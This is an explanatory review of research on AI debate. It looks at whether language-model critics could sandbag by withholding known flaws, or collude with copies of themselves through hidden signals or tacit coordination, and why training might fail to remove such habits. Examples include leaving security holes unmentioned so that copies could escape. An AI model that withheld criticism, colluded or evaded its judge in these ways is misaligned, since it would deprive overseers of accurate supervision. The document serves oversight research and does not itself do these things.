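# Evidence on collusion and sandbagging in language-model debate experiments

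## What debate training is and what going easy would look like

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check. Two models argue about an answer, a judge reads the debate and picks a winner, and the verdict serves as the models' training reward. The judge is a person or another model, usually weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to try it. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere now work on it with language models as debaters.

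Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge in a footnote to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind, that even in theory the verdict in a debate tracks correctness only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win. (In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model makes many attempts, another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.) A debater that notices a fatal error in its opponent's answer and doesn't point it out gives the judge no help.

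### Judging work one cannot check

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can perform them or judge the result. If a person can demonstrate a task, a model can learn it by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In the hard cases, a person cannot tell whether the finished work is right, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this problem by its usual name in the field, scalable oversight, and give the example of an AI research agent inside an AI company that might hand in false results.

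A second AI system could point out the flaws. But an alleged flaw may be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to answer, and so on. The 2018 paper turns this regress into a game. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and decides who won, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

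An example from the paper shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, roughly a million. The judge cannot count them. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Bob does all the searching, so if he declines to point to the false count, Alice's false total stands.

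Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They call this an empirical question, to be tested in each setting.

### Proposer, critic and verdict

Many recent experiments give the two debaters different roles. A proposer gives an answer and a critic responds to it; in longer versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post, the judge casts eight independent votes on each debate. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. A single model plays both roles under different prompts and learns from both, which is known as self-play. Each debater reasons before it writes, and neither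 the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for the proposer, from 0 to 1, after reading answer a and critique c. The critic receives 1 − J(a, c). *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) describes the ideal case, where each model tries as hard as it can. The critic picks the critique that minimizes J(a, c), and the proposer picks the answer that scores highest against its strongest critique. A critic goes easy when it has found a critique that would lower J further but deliberately sends a weaker one. For example, if J is the proposer's share of eight votes, a critic that could have won six votes by naming an error but wins one with a mild reply gives up 0.625 of reward.

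A critic that argues hard is not necessarily honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie, since they discard it after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. A critic that attacks every answer may therefore be dishonest without going easy, and one that concedes a correct answer may just be honest.

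### Training with debate, and running a debate once

The 2018 proposal is to train debaters on the verdicts from thousands of debates. Much of the experimental work uses less compute because it runs debates between existing models, without training them, and measures whether the judge reaches better conclusions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They stated clearly that such inference-only experiments are a proxy, since the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training against the judge has converged. Arcadia Alignment's method falls between the two approaches. It samples many answers and critiques and selects those that score best with the judge, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing any weights.

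When a critic goes easy on its opponent in a one-off debate, its behavior reflects only habits from its earlier training and its prompt, because the debaters receive no reward. During debate training, a critic that goes easy receives less reward, so an experimenter can observe whether the behavior fades.

Experiments also differ in who chooses the sides. In what the 2024 DeepMind paper calls assigned-role debate, the experimenter gives each debater an answer to defend, so one of them is often stuck with a falsehood. In its open debate, one debater argues for the answer that the same model would give if asked directly, and the opponent takes the other. The 2018 proposal lets both agents choose, even the same answer, and Irving and colleagues count it as a merit that nobody has to lie. (Their own small test, with agents revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, did fix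 one agent as honest and the other as a liar.)

Debaters assigned to opposing sides have little room to collude tacitly, because each is instructed to contradict the other. Assigned sides also make weak arguments hard to interpret, because a debater that defends a false answer badly may just have a bad case rather than be holding back. A critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer can go easy on it much more simply, by agreeing.

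### A flaw nobody mentions

Suppose a judge asks whether a statement about whole numbers is true. The proposer says yes and supplies a forty-line proof. The statement is false, and the proof fails at line 23, which divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that can be zero. The critic says the notation is loose but otherwise accepts the proof, and the judge accepts it too.

The false conclusion matters here because the judge in the 2026 DeepMind experiment rules on the final answer, not the reasoning. A bad step toward a correct answer would be a different case.

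The critic was sandbagging if it could have caught the division by zero but deliberately performed below its ability. It can do this without a partner, and the proposer's error may have been an honest mistake. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible motive: a model might hide its skill at monitoring because developers could use that skill to detect its misalignment.

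Exploration hacking is a related behavior in which a model interferes with its own training by avoiding certain actions. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so an action the model never tries is never reinforced. Jang and colleagues define the term by two conditions. First, on a non-negligible part of the training questions, the model almost never produces the outputs its developers want training to arrive at. Second, the model could produce them, meaning that either a similarly worded prompt brings them out or a model with very slightly different weights gives them on the original prompt. A critic that passes over every division by zero throughout a training run, but readily names the error when the prompt changes a little, meets both conditions. It might still win many debates by attacking other things, and its reward curve could look healthy.

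In a conceptual post of September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues extend the term to any unwanted behaviour that preserves itself through reinforcement learning, even in a model unaware that it is being trained. That definition is sensible for finding out which part of a training run has failed, but too broad for deciding whether a critic held back on purpose.

In collusion, both debaters hold back, or mislead the judge together, for an aim they share. Brown and colleagues imagine two debaters that don't mention security holes in a company's code because copies of the model might later escape through them. In the proof example, the proposer would have to know about the error in line 23, or at least want such errors to survive, and count on the critic's silence. The two could coordinate through messages, for instance with an agreed phrase or a signal hidden in innocent-looking text. They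 could also coordinate without messages if each expects the other to act as it does. This is easier to imagine between two copies of one model, which have the same dispositions and may know it.

### Reasons for the silence

The transcript of the debate over the flawed proof fits at least five explanations.

- The critic missed the division by zero.
- It saw the error but expected the judge not to follow the explanation, and spent its words elsewhere.
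- It conceded out of politeness, or from a reluctance to argue that earlier training had given it.
- It agreed because it makes the same mistake itself.
- It saw the error, expected the point to land, and withheld it.

Only the last of these is going easy, and it is collusion only if the proposer shares the aim. An experimenter needs evidence from outside the debate to tell these cases apart.

Ignorance is the easiest to test for, because one can show the same model the same proof outside the debate and ask whether it holds. Brown, Kirch and colleagues did something close to this in the experimental companion to their conceptual post. They kept only questions that their critic model answered correctly when asked directly, so that when it later endorsed a false answer they could say it had known the right one. The filter is good but imperfect. They asked each question only once, in multiple-choice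 form, where a guess can succeed, and a model that knows the right answer may still be unable to find line 23. Failing the direct question is even weaker evidence of ignorance, since a sandbagging model would presumably fail it too. Rewording the question would help, as would briefly training the model on worked examples of spotting errors, because a skill that appears almost at once was probably there before.

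All of this fails against obfuscated arguments, which Buhl and colleagues describe as containing an error that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation. A critic may well suspect that the proof is wrong but be unable to identify the error.

An experimenter can test whether the judge was the obstacle by replacing the critic's reply with a plain statement of what is wrong in line 23. If the verdict does not change, the critic lost nothing by keeping quiet, and in the notation above its silence may even have been the best move available. Irving and colleagues raised this worry using the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge does not know most of the words. Arcadia Alignment reports a more ordinary case, in which critics denied private reasoning raise several false alarms before they reach the real error, and by then the judge has stopped believing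 them. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues separated recognizing errors from persuading the judge by training critics either to classify solutions as right or wrong or to bring the judge round to the true verdict. The critics learned the first task well and the second only slowly. Since the critic's expectation is what counts, it is also worth telling the critic that an expert will be judging and seeing whether it then speaks up.

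A critic's politeness should change with instructions and reward. One prompt in the same experiment, called "Honest Broker", told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only flaws that mattered. Critics given this prompt conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. A polite critic should also be soft on most subjects, whereas one that holds back for a purpose should do so only where silence serves that purpose. This difference is a matter of degree, because ordinary training can leave a model more deferential about medicine, for example, than about algebra.

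Researchers can check for a shared mistake by having the critic attempt the problem before it sees the proof. If its own attempt also divides by zero, the shared mistake is enough to explain why it agreed with the proof. Such mistakes should be common when the same model plays both roles. Brown and colleagues compared how often their debaters agreed on topics where the debaters had instructions to underperform with how often they agreed on other topics. Collusion should raise the agreement rate on the first set of topics, but so would topics that are harder for the model, so the independent attempts are needed as well.

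Deliberate withholding is the remaining explanation if the critic can name the error, the judge would have accepted the criticism, a blunter prompt changes nothing and the critic's own attempt is sound. It would be better to have direct evidence, such as the critic mentioning line 23 in its private reasoning and giving a motive for leaving it out, though private reasoning that never mentions the line proves little. Buhl and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the critic's motives, in which the critic keeps training against a frozen proposer while researchers track the proposer's reward. A sharp fall in that reward would show that the critic had left effective criticisms unused, but not why. If the critic kept avoiding those criticisms during the extra training, the reward would not fall.

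To test whether the proposer is also involved, experimenters can plant the same error in a proof from an unrelated model and tell the critic where the proof came from. A critic that stays silent regardless of the author is acting alone, while one that stays silent only for its own copy is at least favouring that copy. The case for collusion then depends on whether the copy leaves errors where it can expect the critic to stay silent about them. Paraphrasing the proposer's text would destroy most hidden signals but not tacit coordination, which doesn't depend on wording.

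## Why the reward should punish going easy, and how the habit could survive

Suppose the judge accepts the proof that divides by zero in line 23 with probability 0.8 if the critic keeps quiet about the error, and 0.3 if the critic explains it. These numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any debate in which the critic receives one minus the proposer's reward.

| | Proposer's expected reward | Critic's expected reward | Sum |
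|---|---|---|---|
| Critic stays silent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Critic explains the error | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Speaking raises the critic's reward from 0.2 to 0.7, so a critic that wants reward will speak. Even a critic with no interest in reward should gradually start speaking too, because training reinforces the replies that earn more.

### No surplus to share

Unlike firms that fix prices, which both earn more at their customers' expense, two debaters can't both gain by going easy on each other, because their rewards always sum to 1. If the critic stays silent, it loses 0.5 and the proposer gains 0.5. Any motive to collude therefore has to come from outside the game.

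This penalty for going easy depends on the debaters' rewards having a constant sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both act honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to check the agents against, so they could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Suppose each debater received a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepted a proof that the critic had endorsed. The critic would then get 0.8 for endorsing the flawed proof, more than the 0.7 it could get for exposing it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, states more generally that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

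In practice, the rewards sometimes deviate slightly from a constant sum. Kenton and colleagues deduct reward from critiques in proportion to how far they exceed a word limit. If the critic must exceed the limit to explain line 23, the pair earns slightly more in total when the critic keeps quiet. The critic itself still earns more by speaking as long as the deduction is below 0.5, so this is a weak reason for silence, and a concise critic avoids the deduction.

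Repeated debates don't create a surplus either. If two debaters agree to go easy on each other and swap roles after each debate, each earns 0.2 as critic and 0.8 as proposer, a total of 1 over two debates. If both had attacked, each would have earned 0.7 as critic and 0.3 as proposer, also a total of 1. A debater that attacks as critic after its partner has gone easy on it earns 1.5. Irving and colleagues make the general point that in a repeated zero-sum game, a debater loses nothing by treating each debate as separate.

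They describe one way both agents could get around the zero-sum reward. A sufficiently strong agent might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. They answer that the other agent could win by reporting the attempt, but this works only if that agent prefers one ordinary win to winning forever.

### Two roles, one set of weights

Self-play seems to remove the incentive not to go easy, because both players share the same weights and their rewards add up to 1 whatever the critic does. An algorithm that adjusted the weights to raise this total could not increase it.

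Debate training avoids this by treating each turn as a separate decision. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of the debate at random. If it is the critic's, they hold one of the proposer's solutions fixed, sample several critiques of it and have the judge rule on each. The update uses only those critiques, so the proposer's gain from a silent critic doesn't affect it. For the same flawed proof, a critique that points out the error gets an average reward of 0.7 and one that stays silent gets 0.2, so training makes the critic more likely to point out the error.

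If the critic counted its copy's reward as its own, it would see a total of 1 whether it spoke up or stayed silent, so a very slight outside motive could decide its choice. The training update would still penalize the silent reply for earning 0.5 less. Training therefore pushes the weights away from silence whether or not the model cares about its reward, provided that training sometimes samples a reply in which the critic speaks up.

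### How strong an outside motive must be

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, offer a way to put a number on such a motive. Their debater maximises

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success at the task, Ψ measures how well the debate serves a hidden objective, and λ is the weight of that objective. Let Φ be the critic's chance of winning, and let Ψ be 1 if the flawed proof survives and 0 if it doesn't. Silence is then worth 0.2 + 0.8λ to the critic and speaking is worth 0.7 + 0.3λ. Silence is better only if λ is above 1, which means that the critic values the survival of the flaw more than a win. If its aim is to hide a skill, which silence does for certain and speaking never does, a λ above 0.5 is enough.

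The required weight falls as the gain from naming the flaw shrinks. Holland and colleagues are mainly interested in hidden objectives that a debater can pursue without lowering its chance of winning, because many different arguments would win. In their formal model, a proposer slightly changes the probabilities it reports to pass the judge information unrelated to the question, and still wins as often as before. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

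A critic has the same freedom, although their example involves no withheld criticism. If a program contains a harmless bug and a security hole, and either would persuade the judge, the critic can win by pointing out the bug and never mention the hole. Because the reward only penalises losing, a critic that wins anyway is not penalised for leaving out a flaw.

### When the critic almost never speaks

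Even a large gain has no effect on training if the critic never collects it. Let q be the probability that the critic names the error. Its average reward is 0.2 + 0.5q, so a critique that names the error beats the average by 0.5(1 − q). Such critiques make up a fraction q of the samples. The push that training gives toward speaking is proportional to the product:

0.5 × q(1 − q)

(This is the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of speaking, the scale on which a model's outputs set its probabilities.)

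Many algorithms learn by comparing a group of replies to the same prompt. If each critique in a group of eight has an independent chance q of naming the error, the chance that at least one names it is 1 − (1 − q)⁸.

| Probability of speaking, q | Push toward speaking | Groups of eight with a spoken criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.8% |

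At q = 0.001, only about one group in 125 contains anything worth reinforcing. If training followed this slope at a constant rate, q would take about 75 times as long to rise from 0.001 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 0.5. Real networks don't follow the slope so neatly, and an algorithm that rescales the rewards within each group reduces the slowdown. But comparing replies within a group can't favour a criticism that none of them made. Brown and colleagues used a variant that also makes the sampled replies less likely when a whole group fails, which moves a critic away from its usual silence but not toward any particular criticism.

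The reward can vary even when every critique in a group is silent. If the judge casts a single vote, each silent critique wins with probability 0.2, and about 83% of all-silent groups contain both wins and losses. Training then reinforces the silent critiques that won by chance.

*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, names two conditions that would make it easy for a critic to keep q that low. The model already knows the better action, and that action is so different from what it does instead that random sampling won't produce it. The analysis gives the example of a hypothetical model that discovered an unknown Linux vulnerability earlier in training. Developers now reward the model for breaking into Linux machines, but it never mentions the vulnerability.

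The critic in the proof example meets the first condition if it has noticed the division by zero. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because training could reach the full criticism in small steps, which is not possible with a secret password. A critic that comments on the proof at all may sometimes write that the step around line 23 needs checking. That is close to naming the error and might win a few votes, so training could build on it.

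Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* gives another reason to think the habit is fragile. When training reinforces a slip, the update may weaken the habit on other questions too. The model would then slip more often, giving training more slips to reinforce. If this cascade is real, a critic could keep holding back only if it almost never slipped.

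The evidence for a cascade is mixed. Redwood had earlier trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Demonstrations of good work were effective at removing the poor performance, even on questions unlike those demonstrated. Reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts was reasonably efficient, but not efficient enough to suggest a rapid cascade. These models had no coherent aim and probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging, so a model with a reason to hold back could behave differently.

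The same notes suggest training critics hard on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. This directly raises the table's q, and raising q from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the push 90 times stronger. It may not work for flaws that the critic is confident no human could have found, which are the ones where a judge most needs a critic.

### From a slip to a changed habit

The habit could survive even if the critic sometimes slips. Brown and colleagues divide the process by which reinforcement learning removes a behaviour into five stages, each of which depends on the one before: opportunity, failed execution, reward change, update and generalisation.

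The reward can penalize the critic for holding back only if training includes cases where it would hold back. If the critic ignores division by zero but no training proof divides by zero, or if it is silent only about medicine and every question is about algebra, the habit is never penalized. The trigger can be even narrower. Brown and colleagues imagine a model that sandbags only if it believes the year is 2027 or later.

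Debate can also leave the critic with fewer flawed proofs to catch as the proposer improves. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this, but they knew of no guarantee that it would. A critic that stays silent because it has lost the skill of exposing lies is not sandbagging.

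Execution fails when the critic speaks up instead of holding back as it normally would, or holds back so clumsily that the judge notices. Brown and colleagues give the example of a debater that defends a wrong answer by appealing to a mysterious protocol and loses reward for it. Simple strategies fail less often. On a multiple-choice test, always picking A takes no thought, whereas picking a wrong answer on purpose means working out the right one, which may slip out. Similarly, a critic that never checks algebra is less likely to slip than one that finds the error and suppresses it. Penalizing clumsy silence may make the critic better at concealment instead of more forthcoming.

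The slip must then change the reward. In the example, the gain is 0.5 because the judge usually follows the explanation. A weaker judge that still accepts the proof with probability 0.75 after hearing the explanation would cut the gain to 0.05, making the push toward speaking ten times weaker. A coarse reward also weakens this push, because a win-or-lose verdict often gives a good critique and a mediocre one the same score. The gain disappears if the critic can win just as easily by complaining about the notation.

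Even a clear change in reward may not update the model much. The verdict comes only at the end, so in a long debate the algorithm cannot easily link it to the statement responsible. Two common methods for stabilising training also preserve old habits. A KL penalty lowers the reward when the model moves away from its starting behaviour, which favours silence if the critic was silent at the start. Clipping limits how far a batch of training data can shift the probability of any one output. With a limit of 20%, a batch would raise the probability of a criticism from 0.001 to only about 0.0012, however large its reward.

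Finally, what the critic learns on one proof has to generalise to others. Training on a few topics may remove a single overall policy of holding back everywhere, but separate habits may disappear one at a time. This step failed in Brown and colleagues' self-play experiments. The judge penalised the underperformance and the weights changed, but improvement on other questions barely carried over to the targeted ones.

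The stages work like factors in a product, so the habit survives if any of them is close to zero, even if the model has no strategy. Continued silence after training is therefore poor evidence of intent.

The account is a useful checklist, but it doesn't predict how much a given training run will correct the behaviour. It also covers only training that rewards or penalises the behaviour itself. Training on seemingly unrelated tasks could remove the habit too, but Brown and colleagues set this possibility aside because it is harder to analyse. Applying the checklist will be slow, since they needed a long time to find the failed stage even in a model whose bad behaviour they had specified themselves.

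### Copies as partners

Brown and colleagues argue that similarity between debaters makes collusion easier and more attractive. Copies of one model probably have similar goals, so they could have a strong incentive to collude.

They add two conditions in a footnote: the copies must recognize that they are copies, and their goals must not come from their prompts, which may differ between the roles. The second condition matters a good deal for today's debaters, who are prompted to beat each other, because a model that takes its goals mostly from its instructions has little reason to protect its opponent.

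Copies of the same model may also find it easier to agree on a code for hidden messages. To collude without messages, each copy would have to reason that the other will make the same decision it does.

That reasoning is familiar from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each is tempted to defect. Two copies that expect to act alike have a reason to cooperate there, since both score higher if they do. The debate reward gives them no such reason. If both copies act alike, each averages 0.5 across the two roles, whether they always attack or hold back whenever they are the critic. Holding back together is therefore worthwhile only if they have a hidden aim beyond the reward.

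Self-play also discourages collusion, because a critic that points out a flaw instead of staying silent is rewarded immediately. Brown and colleagues see this as strong pressure to defect. They expect collusion in self-play to depend greatly on whether a critic ever deviates from it, leaving aside odd effects of generalisation.

Shared weights make a slip more consequential. A human conspirator can keep colluding after a partner stops, but in self-play both partners run on the same weights, so an update that makes the critic point out errors changes the proposer too. The proposer also starts to lose reward for the errors it leaves in, which weakens its part in the collusion. Until a slip occurs, however, shared weights mean that every copy stays silent about errors when it plays the critic.

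Brown and colleagues suggest pairing different models, or hiding details of the opponent, to make collusion harder. But different models may be unevenly matched. Irving and colleagues favoured identical weights because debate needs evenly matched sides, and a much stronger proposer could tell lies that its critic can't refute.

### What to assume about the debaters

Buhl and colleagues' safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, relies on evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. They call this evidence an exploration guarantee. A critic at q = 0.001 gives up almost 0.5 in reward on every proof like the one above, which the guarantee should rule out. The guarantee is attractive because nobody has to find out what the critic wants or agree on what counts as scheming.

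Their argument depends heavily on the guarantee. They need to show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do much better by adopting a different policy. They propose diminishing returns from further training as one piece of evidence. But a critic that almost never speaks would show the same diminishing returns, because training would have almost nothing to reinforce, so only the guarantee distinguishes that case from equilibrium.

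Buhl and colleagues list early ideas for obtaining a guarantee, such as training a separate model to predict the returns to exploration, but say they don't know how to get a robust one and call this a major gap. They also claim that exploration hacking is the main thing preventing training from reaching the equilibrium, but describe this claim as mostly a hunch.

A guarantee about average reward would still let a critic stay silent about some flaws. If a critic always conceals a kind of flaw that appears in one debate in a thousand, it loses an average of only 0.0005 of reward per debate, which a developer would hardly call substantial. Buhl and colleagues limit the damage by restricting their case to low-stakes deployments, where a few bad outputs can't cause serious harm and training continues during use. The guarantee also doesn't help if the judge wouldn't have understood the criticism,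 because the critic then loses no reward by staying silent. Buhl and colleagues treat the quality of the judging as a separate assumption.

In the post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept that AIs which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do so, and to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". For developers who want to use debate as a check on possibly misaligned models in use, they likewise recommend training the models with debate first, then sometimes running full debates to catch bad behaviour.

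They don't explain "locally", but the formula suggests a reading. The reward pushes a critic toward speaking most strongly if it starts at q = 0.5, and hardly at all if it starts at 0.999. Even at 0.999, the critic's rare silences earn less than its other replies, so the reward doesn't make silence more common. This is a good argument against collusion that would have to develop during debate training, but it depends on the judge rewarding valid criticism and has little bearing on a habit the model already has when that training begins.

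A model might acquire this habit while training on other tasks, where no debate opponent would catch it. It could then start debate training as a frank critic on most subjects, but with q near 0.001 on the few where it has something to protect. Near that value, the reward would barely push q up. Kenton and colleagues tested debate against misalignment only by prompting debaters to mislead, which they call a relatively mild stress test.

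They also hope that accurate rewards will keep a model from learning that cheating works, and so from generalising to worse behaviour. If they do, a model that starts out behaving well will be more likely to stay that way, at least on the tasks where developers use debate.

Irving and colleagues described a similar difficulty in 2018 when discussing agents that try to manipulate the judge. They gave two reasons a system may be safer: its agents may stay honest throughout training, and debate may be able to correct a sudden large defection. They thought a system that is safe only for the first reason is probably not stable under a large disturbance. The DeepMind argument relies mostly on the first reason.

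Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well developers can know the model they start with. If they could show that a critic names known flaws in even a tenth of debates on every sensitive subject, more than half of the groups of eight would contain a critique worth reinforcing, and the DeepMind argument would be fairly convincing as long as the updates generalised. Without such measurements, Buhl and colleagues are right to ask for separate evidence that the critic isn't holding back.

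## Debates with assigned sides

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran experiments in which they assigned each debater an answer to defend. They were testing whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, and none of them set out to detect cooperation between the two sides. These experiments are the main early evidence that debate works, so it matters whether debaters who went easy on each other could have affected the results without anyone noticing.

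### From hired writers to trained models

Nearly all of this work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories. For each question, the experimenters kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater.

The first experiments used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for an answer to a question about a story, using at most 500 characters and short extracts from the text. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. On the largest group of questions, they were right 73.3% of the time when they saw only the extracts and 71.7% when they saw the arguments too. These writers never saw the opposing argument. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans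 Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to attack the earlier arguments and gave judges up to five minutes, but the judges did no better.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, who saw only the parts the debaters quoted. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. They also ran both procedures with GPT-4 as the expert.

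Later experiments kept the hidden story and used only models as debaters. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to convince a judge model that was learning at the same time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three-round debates between existing models and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of up to 16 drafts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on debates against copies of itself.

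| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | People | 72.2% | 74.8% (extracts only) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Radhakrishnan | Trained Claude 2 | Trained Claude 2 | 77.7% | 67.0% (no arguments) |
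| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% (consultancy) |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because the judges had different access to the story and the first group could abstain.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate on other kinds of task as well. Debate again beat consultancy, but they warned that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant so often argues for a falsehood. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if it clearly outperformed a judge who answers without the article or matched one who has it, but it did neither.

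*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. This overstates the evidence for debate in one case. When GPT-4 was the expert, Michael and colleagues found no significant difference, and judges were slightly more accurate under consultancy.

### How giving up can look like progress

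Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. When sides are assigned, one debater always defends a false answer. If that debater holds back, the judge is more likely to be right, and the experiment looks more successful.

Suppose a judge is right in 76% of debates when both sides try their hardest, and in 95% when the debater with the false answer holds back. (The second figure is invented.) If that debater holds back in a fifth of debates, overall accuracy is:

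0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 95% = 79.8%

The rise of almost four points is about as large as the gain Arnesen and colleagues measured when they trained their debaters. Their gain has a better explanation, since the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. But accuracy alone would not have been enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Debate's designers fear the opposite failure, in which the debater with the true answer lets a falsehood pass. If this happened in another fifth of debates and cut accuracy in them to 57%, average accuracy would return to exactly 76%. That is the same average as if no debater had gone easy, although one would have done so in two out of five debates.

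If both debaters held back in the same debate, the judge would learn little from either, and its accuracy would fall. Khan and colleagues' model judge answered only 48% of questions correctly without any help. An experimenter who saw accuracy fall toward that level would still need to consider ordinary explanations first, such as hard questions or incompetent debaters.

Judge accuracy is also insensitive to rebuttals, where a debater would mostly go easy. Arnesen and colleagues tested a version called double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers but neither speaker sees the other's. Accuracy was 75%, against 77% for debate. Single-round debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, produced judgments as accurate as two-round debates. The authors conclude that either the debaters failed to refute each other meaningfully or the judge got nothing from the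 refutations. In such a setting, a debater could drop its rebuttals with little effect on accuracy.

Win rates also fail to show whether a model goes easy on its own copy, because one copy wins and the other loses however hard they try. Khan and colleagues gave debaters Elo ratings from a tournament that never matched a model against itself, then measured judge accuracy in debates between copies. A model that went easy only on its copies would have kept its full tournament rating.

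Their ratings do suggest a test, however. They gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the first is 200 points higher, the Elo formula predicts that in a debate between two copies the judge will pick the correct answer with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

If accuracy in debates between copies were far from this prediction, the model would be arguing differently when it faced itself. Khan and colleagues used different questions for the tournament and the debates between copies, so a fair comparison would need new matches on a common set. It would also need to rule out the effect of misreadings of the story that copies may share.

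### The debates that nobody examined

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that the judge got wrong, roughly two dozen, and tagged the causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater, who argued for the correct answer, failed to present important evidence. In 21%, that debater did not respond to the opponent. The second figure is the closest any of these experiments comes to a count of withheld criticism, but it covers only about five debates, all between people, and the tag doesn't record why the debater didn't respond.

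Khan and colleagues also examined the causes of their human judges' mistakes. The most common was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. They took this as a sign that their debaters were far from optimal, which is the natural reading. The debaters had a private scratchpad for reasoning before they argued, and it might have revealed an intention to hold back, but the paper's main text includes nothing from it.

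Both groups read only the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. When the debater with the false answer gives up, the verdict is usually right, so the groups would rarely read the transcript. This kind of error analysis can therefore reveal weaknesses on the true side but almost never on the false side.

Michael and colleagues wrote that their dishonest debaters might have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, in which case some of the 84% would be due to those debaters' mistakes. They also explained that such mistakes are hard to find because a researcher has to invent the argument the debater didn't make, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have answered it.

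Parrish and colleagues had already tried something similar in their two-round study. They picked four stories at random, and two of the researchers read each story in full. They scored the arguments on both sides from 1 to 10, regardless of which side had won, according to whether they could think of a more convincing one. They intended the score to show whether writers had made the best effort they reasonably could. Counter-arguments for the correct answer averaged 7.9 and those for the incorrect answer 7.1. The researchers also checked whether each counter-argument addressed the argument it was supposed to attack, and 90% did on the correct side and 85% on the incorrect side.

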